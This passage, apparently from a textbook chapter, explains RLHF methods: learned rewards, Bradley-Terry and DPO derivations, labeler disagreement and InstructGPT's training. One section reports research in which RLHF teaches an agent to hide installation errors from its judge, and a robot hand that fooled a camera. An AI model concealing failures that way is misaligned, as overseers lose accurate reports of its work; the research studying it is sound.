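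In translation, the evidence for a learned reward is weaker. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) trained models to score well on BLEURT, a metric learned from human ratings of translations. The model produced ten candidate translations of each sentence, and training raised the probability of the highest-scoring candidate relative to the lowest-scoring one. The paper also trained a second set of models in the same way, with a smoothed form of BLEU as the reward.

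Rewarding BLEURT lowered BLEU in three of the four language pairs. For Japanese to English it fell from 28.81 to 20.75, a drop that would normally suggest that a system was broken. Crowd workers compared the models two at a time on 50 sentences from each of three language pairs, including Japanese to English. They judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). The table gives the share of sentences, combined across the three language pairs, on which the majority preferred the first model, then the share for the second. The rest were ties.

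| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward against imitation only | 24% to 22% | 21% to 21% | 23% to 17% |
| BLEU reward against imitation only | 26% to 16% | 21% to 17% | 22% to 16% |
| BLEURT reward against BLEU reward | 27% to 23% | 23% to 23% | 25% to 22% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training improves coverage and tends to improve adequacy. Coverage was the only quality on which the BLEURT-trained models beat the imitation-trained ones in every language pair. But the BLEU-trained models did at least as well against the imitation-trained ones, and did better on adequacy. Each figure is based on at most 150 sentences, so a margin of a few points is only a few votes. The judges mostly compared translations with a reference and did not have to know the source language.

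The Japanese result may be the firmest. The BLEURT model scored eight BLEU points lower than the original, but the judges saw little difference in adequacy, preferring the BLEURT model in 26% of cases and the original in 29%. Both models must have found acceptable ways to say the same thing, with only the original using the reference's words. BLEURT also behaved oddly in that changing one surname to another could shift its score a lot, even when the two translations were about equally good.

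### Learning to value what people value

BLEURT and the reward that Böhm and colleagues used came from existing ratings. The research that led to RLHF as OpenAI later used it collected new judgements, and it began with simulated robots rather than language. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained these robots on standard tasks with about 700 comparisons and came close to the performance achieved with the programmed reward. They also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, using 900 comparisons gathered in under an hour. The approach is appealing for text because people can recognize a good summary, as they can a backflip, without being able to write a formula for one.

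In the first attempt with a pretrained language model, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, the summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, skipping the irrelevant opening. Labelers rated these summaries highly, but the researchers thought less of them. Labelers may have relied on copying as a sign of accuracy, because a copied sentence can't misreport its source and is easy to check. The reward had captured what the labelers chose, so the new problem was in their choices.

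Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article, which scored an average of 6.23 out of 7, to the reference summary, which scored 5.54. Some of that gap came from length, since the three sentences were about 50% longer, but a small advantage remained after adjusting for it. When the researchers checked a sample of these judgements, they generally agreed with the labelers. For this collection of news articles, copying was a reasonable strategy, and the references were poor. This was a main reason for moving to Reddit posts, where simple copying does badly.

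Stiennon and colleagues also changed how they worked with labelers. Ziegler and colleagues had collected choices while the policy was training, whereas Stiennon and colleagues sent out large batches, retrained on everything collected so far, then repeated the process. They hired labelers who agreed with them on a trial set, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. On comparisons that both groups judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

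This care improves the reward but also changes what it represents. The instructions ranked the qualities of a good summary, and the researchers selected and coached labelers to match their own judgement. The "human preference" in this experiment is therefore largely one research team's preference, applied consistently by people it had trained. That seems harmless for summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues say it would be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about what good behaviour is.

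### Summaries that labelers preferred to the originals

The main test used posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, which served as references. Every model first went through the same kind of training to imitate these summaries. Labelers then compared a model's summary with the writer's and picked the better one, so a score of 50% means the model did as well as the writers.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while an imitation-trained model ten times its size won 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won roughly 70%. In separate ratings, labelers gave this larger model's summaries a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for an imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% for the post authors' own summaries. The feedback-trained models improved on accuracy and coherence,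 but they improved most on coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes.

The feedback models' better coverage could come from length, because they wrote longer summaries, which can hold more. Stiennon and colleagues had kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and limited the models to under 48, so that the lengths overlapped enough to compare. After they adjusted for length, the larger model's win rate fell by about five percentage points, to around 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

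The models also did well on news articles, which they had not trained on. Summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got ratings almost as high as those from a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although the feedback model's were about half as long. This suggests that the feedback model had learned more than the quirks of Reddit, or of labelers reading Reddit.

### ROUGE against the reward model, without reinforcement learning

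The losing models were trained only by imitation, so these results don't compare a learned reward with a metric. Stiennon and colleagues made that comparison with best-of-N sampling. An imitation-trained model writes N summaries of a post, a scoring method picks the highest-scoring one, and labelers compare it with the reference summary. Raising N selects more strongly for a high score without changing the model's parameters.

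As N grew, summaries selected using ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a substantially lower win rate, than those selected using the reward models. Optimizing a policy too far against an early reward model eventually made its summaries worse, but labelers still preferred the best results from any of the reward models to the best from ROUGE.

This experiment also bears on the two objections to the earlier ones. Best-of-N involves no policy gradient, so the peakiness effect can't explain the outcome. It also has a strong anchor built in, because every candidate comes from the imitation-trained model. The distance it can move from that model has an exact formula:

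$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the KL penalty is based on it. It is 3.2 for $N = 64$ and 5.2 for $N = 512$, compared with 18.0 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Selection by ROUGE therefore fell behind even though every summary available to it was one that the imitation-trained model would write anyway. The lack of a constraint keeping the policy close to its starting model may explain the broken sentences of 2017, but it doesn't explain why ROUGE fell behind here.

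The comparison favoured the reward models in two ways. The judges came from the same carefully trained group whose choices the reward models were trained to predict. ROUGE was also computed against only one reference summary per post, written by a Reddit user. Several references by skilled writers might have improved the selections made with ROUGE.

### The missing comparison

Better references would also have helped the imitation-trained models, and this difference in data quality is a major limitation of the experiment. The feedback models learned from tens of thousands of judgements by paid, supervised labelers, while the imitation-trained models learned from whatever Reddit users had written under their own posts. Part of the gap between 61% and 43% could therefore come from paying for careful human work of any kind, rather than from using comparisons specifically.

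A fair test would spend the same labeler time on writing good summaries, train a model to imitate them, and see which model readers prefer. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left the test out because it was too expensive. Böhm and colleagues partly answer the question by pointing out that they needed only 2,500 rated summaries to train their reward, while the best imitation-trained systems used 287,000 pairs of articles and references. But the part of their system that rewrites sentences had learned from reference summaries, so the ratings only supplemented the imitation data.

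The case for comparisons over demonstrations therefore rested partly on an expectation that comparisons would scale better to tasks where writing a good answer takes great skill or a long time. Stiennon and colleagues expected this because judging two answers is often easier than producing one. Reddit summaries are a poor test of this expectation because most people can write one in a minute or two.

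## Theory: what can be learned from comparisons

Developers could ask labelers to score each answer from 1 to 5 and train a reward model to predict the scores. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead, mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Scores depend on how strict the labeler is, but a labeler comparing two answers judges both by the same standard.

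"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" includes tests that replaced human feedback with feedback computed from each task's programmed reward. For the simulated robots, learning to predict which of two clips had the higher reward worked much better than learning to predict the reward itself, probably because rewards varied so much in size. For Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

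The advantage of comparisons is less clear for text. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 university students rate 800 English translations of German sentences from 1 to 5, and had 14 choose between pairs of the same translations. Agreement between students was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main weakness of ratings is that people apply different standards, but this has a simple statistical remedy. Adjusting for each student's strictness raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. Dropping the least consistent students raised it to 0.51 for ratings, with eight students left, and to 0.39 for choices, with five left.

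### From choices to scores

A comparison shows only which answer won, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. RLHF usually gets from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the chance of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

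Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of beating B.

To fit the scores, developers look for values that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a loss to minimize:

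$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

The average is over the comparisons in the dataset. For each prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, when the labeler prefers A, and 1.31 when the labeler prefers B. Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite result. That probability is 0.27 when A wins and 0.73 when B wins, so surprising choices change the scores most. InstructGPT used a variant of this loss.

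A labeler's accidental click can produce the largest loss of any comparison. If two answers' scores are 10 points apart and the labeler picks the lower-scoring one, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from any one comparison at about 3.

Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 100 to scores of 2 and 1 leaves the predicted chance that the first answer is preferred at 73%, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another. Stiennon and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that their reference summaries averaged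 zero.

The estimated gap in reward between two answers depends on how consistently people choose one over the other. A 73% majority implies a gap of 1, and a 95% majority implies a gap of about 3. The model thus treats agreement as a measure of how much better an answer is, which is a strong assumption.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

A policy trained only to maximize the learned score would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time, even if that score was a mistake. The KL penalty counteracts this. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, the full objective is

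$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy.

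This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. To see why this is the optimum, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective for a single prompt:

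$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the second answer's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^2$, or about 0.74, while the first answer's stays at 0.9. After rescaling, the second answer has a probability of about 0.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the second answer's probability rises to about 0.9996.

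Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the resulting probabilities, because the constant cancels when they are rescaled. The arbitrary level of the scores is therefore harmless, but errors in the differences between scores do affect the probabilities. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by one point, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the error multiplies that answer's odds by about 22,000, which helps explain how over-optimization can happen.

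### PPO and direct preference optimization

$Z(x)$ can't be computed directly for a language model because it is a sum over every possible text. PPO instead approaches the optimum by trial and error, using batches of sampled answers. A network called the value function predicts the reward to expect at each point in an answer. The advantage, $A_t$, is the actual reward, after the KL deduction, minus this prediction. It plays the same role as reward minus baseline in REINFORCE.

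PPO then makes several updates from the same batch, which is efficient but risky, since the samples become outdated as the policy changes. It limits the risk by maximizing the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy wrote the sample, and the clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Take a token with a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability above 0.12 brings no further gain until the policy has written a new batch. Clipping limits how far the policy can profitably move in one round. It does not limit the total distance over many rounds, which is why RLHF needs the KL penalty as well.

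PPO requires a lot of machinery. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the policy, reward model and value function were all the same size, and the penalty also requires probabilities from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model and the value function. As Chen and colleagues explain, the method comes from solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward:

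$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward function, which anyone can calculate from its probabilities up to a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

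In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.5$, the second answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.45 and the first's fell from 0.9 to 0.55. Half the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios of new to old probability is 1, which matches the gap in reward. Training now resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that each example is a pair of answers.

DPO and PPO share an optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the data are plentiful and the networks can represent the solution. With limited data, they can produce different policies. PPO scores new answers as the policy changes, while standard DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs that may be very different from the answers the policy later generates.

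Chen and colleagues also review theoretical guarantees on how much data is needed. One covers a variant of DPO that collects new comparisons during training and favours reward functions that predict high rewards, so that the policy tries answers of uncertain quality. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the average reward lost per round, compared with the best policy, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Cutting this loss to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons.

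But the bound also contains the factor $\exp(2r_{\max} + r_{\max}/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the feature weights. If $r_{\max}$ is 1, the factor is about 20 for $\beta = 1$ and about 163,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, so the guarantee has little practical value with a weak penalty. A later version avoids the exponential factor in a simplified setting, but its average loss shrinks more slowly.

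### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who reads it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents when people want different things. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a labeler's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeler is.

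Their example is a college-advice chatbot whose developers ask users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth +10 to the other 20%. The average value is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so the chatbot should include the information if the aim is to maximise the average benefit to users. But answers with the information lose 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model scores them 1.39 points lower than answers without it, because each comparison records which answer a user preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

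Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two answers, the learned scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn at random. They also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The two rankings agree if the hidden differences affect all answers in the same random way, so the problem arises when some answers matter far more to some people than to others.

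Ratings could capture how strongly people feel, if everyone's numbers meant the same thing. But Kreutzer and colleagues adjusted for individual rating habits by giving every rater the same spread of scores, which also removes some of this information. It is also unclear whether average value is the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counting gives less weight to extreme views, which hurts the low-income students but may be safer when a small group has dangerous preferences. Labelers can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda rule.

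As a remedy, they propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide where labelers' choices conflict. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which labelers had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then used the reward models to choose between a safe and a harmful answer to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

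| Comparisons used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Mixing the two kinds of judgement without labelling them produced a reward model that scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. Using the bottom of the range nearly halved that rate and slightly reduced helpfulness, while using the average raised the rate to 32.1%. The improvement therefore came from the cautious rule for resolving conflicts, and choosing such a rule means deciding whose objections should count. Surveys would be needed to measure how much labelers really disagree.

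### When an even split hides a large difference

Even if all labelers want the same thing, their choices may not reflect value plus simple noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 50–50 split means two answers are equally good. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that it can also mean labelers failed to notice an important difference. For example, a fluent, well-organized answer might contain an error that takes 20 minutes to find.

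Xing's model multiplies the true gap in value between two answers, $\Delta$, by an attention factor, $a$, and adds a term for habits such as preferring a familiar format. Without such habits, the chance that a labeler chooses the better answer is $\sigma(a\Delta)$. With a gap of 3 and full attention ($a = 1$), labelers choose the better answer 95% of the time. With a tenth of the attention, they choose it 57% of the time, and the fitted gap falls to 0.3. Xing's bounds imply that, at that level of attention, identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error would take at least 37 labels, and that another tenfold drop in attention would multiply this number by about 100. In this simple case, collecting more labels can establish which answer is better, but it cannot distinguish a small gap from a larger one that labelers paid little attention to.

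Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. At one strength of the effect, labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

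To look for such patterns in real data, Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores could reproduce it, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with random noise alone ($p = 0.008$). The excess is real but small, so one score per model describes these votes quite well. The excess may not come from limited attention, since combining votes on different prompts from different people can also create cycles. A good fit also does not prove that the scores reflect quality, because if every voter is fooled by the same confident tone, one set of scores can fit the votes perfectly and still be wrong.

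*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses another challenge to the simple model, from Knox and colleagues (2022). They found that when people compare short clips of behaviour, how far the behaviour falls short of the best available predicts their choices better than the reward collected in each clip. The difference should matter less when labelers compare complete answers, but it could matter for a single reply in a long conversation, where a clarifying question has little value until the next turn.

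Hiring more labelers helps only with some of these problems. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, studied learning from $M$ sources of comparisons over $K$ rounds. The sources could be people or AI judges. For each source, $\omega$ limits the total difference, over all rounds, between its choice probabilities and an ideal judge's. Their algorithm weights comparisons unequally and earns roughly $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$ less total reward than the best policy. They proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

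Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and each source's probabilities are off by five percentage points in every round, so that $\omega$ is 500. Ignoring constants and logarithms, going from one source to 25 lowers the first term from 100 to 20, but the total only from 600 to 520. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be much worse, because the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. These are worst cases. In practice, errors that differ from person to person may partly cancel out, but errors don't cancel when all the labelers overlook the same flaw.

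### Judges who see only part of the work

The derivation also assumes that labelers see everything relevant to an answer's value. This is reasonable when they judge a summary shown next to its source, but less so when they judge an AI agent that runs commands on a computer and then presents a log of its work. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed what RLHF learns when labelers see only part of what happened (*When Your AIs Deceive You*, 2024).

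In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips. It can install CUDA normally or add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had never tried. The table uses their rewards, with an extra penalty of 5 for hiding a failure. It assumes that a judge who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure.

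| What happened with CUDA | True value | Value the judge expects |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −9 | −1 |
| No attempt | 1 | −1 |

If installation works half the time, the open method is worth 3.5 on average and the method that hides errors is worth 1, but the judge would value them at 3.5 and 5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, even though this judge dislikes hidden errors and reports every preference honestly. The result changes only if the judge's suspicion rises above 50%.

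Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy scores better by making people overestimate its results. The definition does not require intent. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the policy actually performs worse in order to avoid being underestimated. For example, if a successful installation normally prints nothing and the judge doubts that silence means success, RLHF can teach the agent to print a long log that the judge would rather not read. They proved that if RLHF settles on a policy that is worse than the true best one, and the best one does not look equally good to the judge, the learned policy must have at least one of these two problems. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. DPO has the same weakness because it fits the same choices.

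One reply is to build the judge's limited view into the reward model. In four small tests with a simulated judge whose beliefs were known exactly, this led to the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method failed in the remaining test because a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, so comparing logs cannot show whether the judge would mind the suppression. Real judges' beliefs are also unknown and vary from person to person.

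### Problems that better practice could fix

Showing the judge the missing information would be more direct. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class partial observability as a tractable problem, meaning that developers could address it with better methods while still using RLHF. Problems they call fundamental would require a method other than RLHF. In one case they cite, people trained a simulated robot hand from flat images, and it learned to move between the camera and an object instead of grasping it. A second camera angle might have shown that the hand wasn't holding the object.

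Casper and colleagues also count careless mistakes and unrepresentative groups of labelers as tractable problems. They consider other problems fundamental, including that people cannot judge difficult work well, even with full information and plenty of time, and that people can be misled. Reward models learn what people approve of, so training favours whatever wins approval, including a confident tone in a wrong answer. They also consider the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental, since every budget is finite.

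They describe the boundary as soft, and the installation example shows why. If the log is ten lines long, displaying the suppressed errors solves the problem. If it has thousands of lines, a labeler with a few minutes per comparison will miss most of the errors even with full access to the log. As the work that people have to judge gets longer and harder, better practice can stop being enough to fix a problem. A problem that is fundamental in this sense may still have a solution outside RLHF. For the installation, a short script could test whether CUDA runs, so nobody would have to judge the log.

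## InstructGPT: how it was trained and what its evaluations found

Most of what OpenAI's customers asked of its language models was closer to writing a story, whose quality no script can test, than to getting CUDA to run, which a script can check. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method that Stiennon and colleagues had used for Reddit summaries to requests of every kind. They started with GPT-3, a pretrained model that customers could already use, in versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and called the trained models InstructGPT.

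### What customers asked for

Labelers sorted customers' prompts into ten types. Open-ended generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, accounted for 45.6% and brainstorming for 11.2%. Classification and question answering, where a program can often check the output against a known answer, made up about 18%. Summarization, the task used in most of the experiments with ROUGE, made up only 4.2%.

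Ouyang and colleagues used these shares to explain why models trained on public research datasets did badly with customers' prompts. Researchers tend to build such datasets around tasks that automatic metrics can grade, so a model can do well on them without being much use to someone who wants ideas or a first draft. ROUGE could score a frog story against a reference story, but two good frog stories may share little wording. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of the models, similarly says that it used human preferences as the reward because the problems it wanted to solve "aren't fully captured by simple automatic metrics".

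The prompts behind these shares came from the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models. The team left out traffic from customers' finished products. A business that classifies thousands of emails a day would do so from its own software, so classification may have made up more of total use than the 3.5% in this sample.

### Three steps and their data

Training followed the same three steps as for summaries, and each step had its own set of prompts.

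| Step | What labelers supplied | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | An example answer | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers had to write the first prompts themselves because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI used those prompts and the labelers' answers to train an early instruction-following model, which it released in January 2021. Customers who tried that model in the Playground supplied most of the prompts for the later steps. The team took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, removed personal information, and did not split any customer's prompts between training and test sets. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the outputs.

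During supervised fine-tuning, the model learned only by imitating example answers, but its loss on answers it had not seen was still a poor guide to what people would like. That loss began to rise after one pass through the examples, which is normally a sign to stop. Further passes nevertheless improved both the model's reward-model score and its ratings from people, so the team made 16 passes and used the reward model to choose the final supervised model.

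### Ranking up to nine answers at once

For each prompt, a labeler read four to nine answers, rated each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all, with ties allowed. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking nine answers is much quicker than judging 36 pairs separately.

The pairs overlap heavily, though. Each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, and a labeler who has put A above B and B above C has already decided between A and C. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because it could receive eight separate updates on the same answer. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update. For one prompt $x$, the loss is

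$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking, with $y_w$ the higher-ranked answer and $y_l$ the lower-ranked one. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged so that a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. It also saves computing, since the reward model needs to read each answer only once to get the score that all of its pairs use.

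InstructGPT used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all three sizes, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A larger reward model could predict labelers' choices slightly better, but its training was unstable, which made it a bad starting point for PPO's value function.

Much of the saving in human effort came from reusing one set of rankings for every policy and every trial of different settings. The table implies that labelers ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 answers. The reward model scored 256,000 answers in one standard training run, so a single run saved little or no labelling.

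Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular labelers by splitting the labelers into five groups, training reward models on four groups' choices and testing them on the fifth's. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% by those in the group left out. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so neither figure leaves much room for improvement. The small drop is good evidence that one contractor's choices help to predict another's, but weak evidence about anyone else, because all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same researchers' instructions.

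### The full objective

In the last step, PPO maximizes

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi_\phi}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi(x)\right]$$

The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The last term, which is new, rewards the policy for still giving a high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues added it because early versions had become worse on public benchmarks. Paulus and colleagues had mixed in an imitation loss for a related reason in 2017, but their loss used reference summaries, while this one uses general text unrelated to the customer's request.

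The team set $\beta$ to 0.02, a weak penalty, and $\gamma$ to 27.8. If two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the reward model predicts that labelers will prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. Leaving aside the pretraining term, the best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or about 148. A policy trained to that optimum would strongly favor answers with only slightly higher scores. The length of training therefore also matters, and each standard run stopped after about eight answers per prompt. The penalty still helped. When the team varied $\beta$, labelers gave the highest ratings to models trained with values around 0.01 to 0.02, and low ratings to models trained with no penalty or with a value of 2.

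### What labelers preferred

The main evaluation used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers compared answers from two models, and the table shows how often they preferred those from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, with 95% confidence intervals.

| InstructGPT compared with | Share preferring InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that demonstrates instruction-following | 71% ± 4 |
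| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 is less impressive than it sounds, because plain GPT-3 often continues an instruction as text instead of following it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Prompted GPT-3 is a fairer comparison. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to add before the customer's request to make GPT-3 behave like an assistant, and the team kept the text with the highest reward-model score. Adding it lowered InstructGPT's win rate by 14 points without any further training of GPT-3.

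The test prompts may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for an instruction-following model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and got similar results.

Labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They were judging usefulness on customers' requests, so the result doesn't show that the small model knew as much. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the small InstructGPT answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.1% for the large GPT-3.

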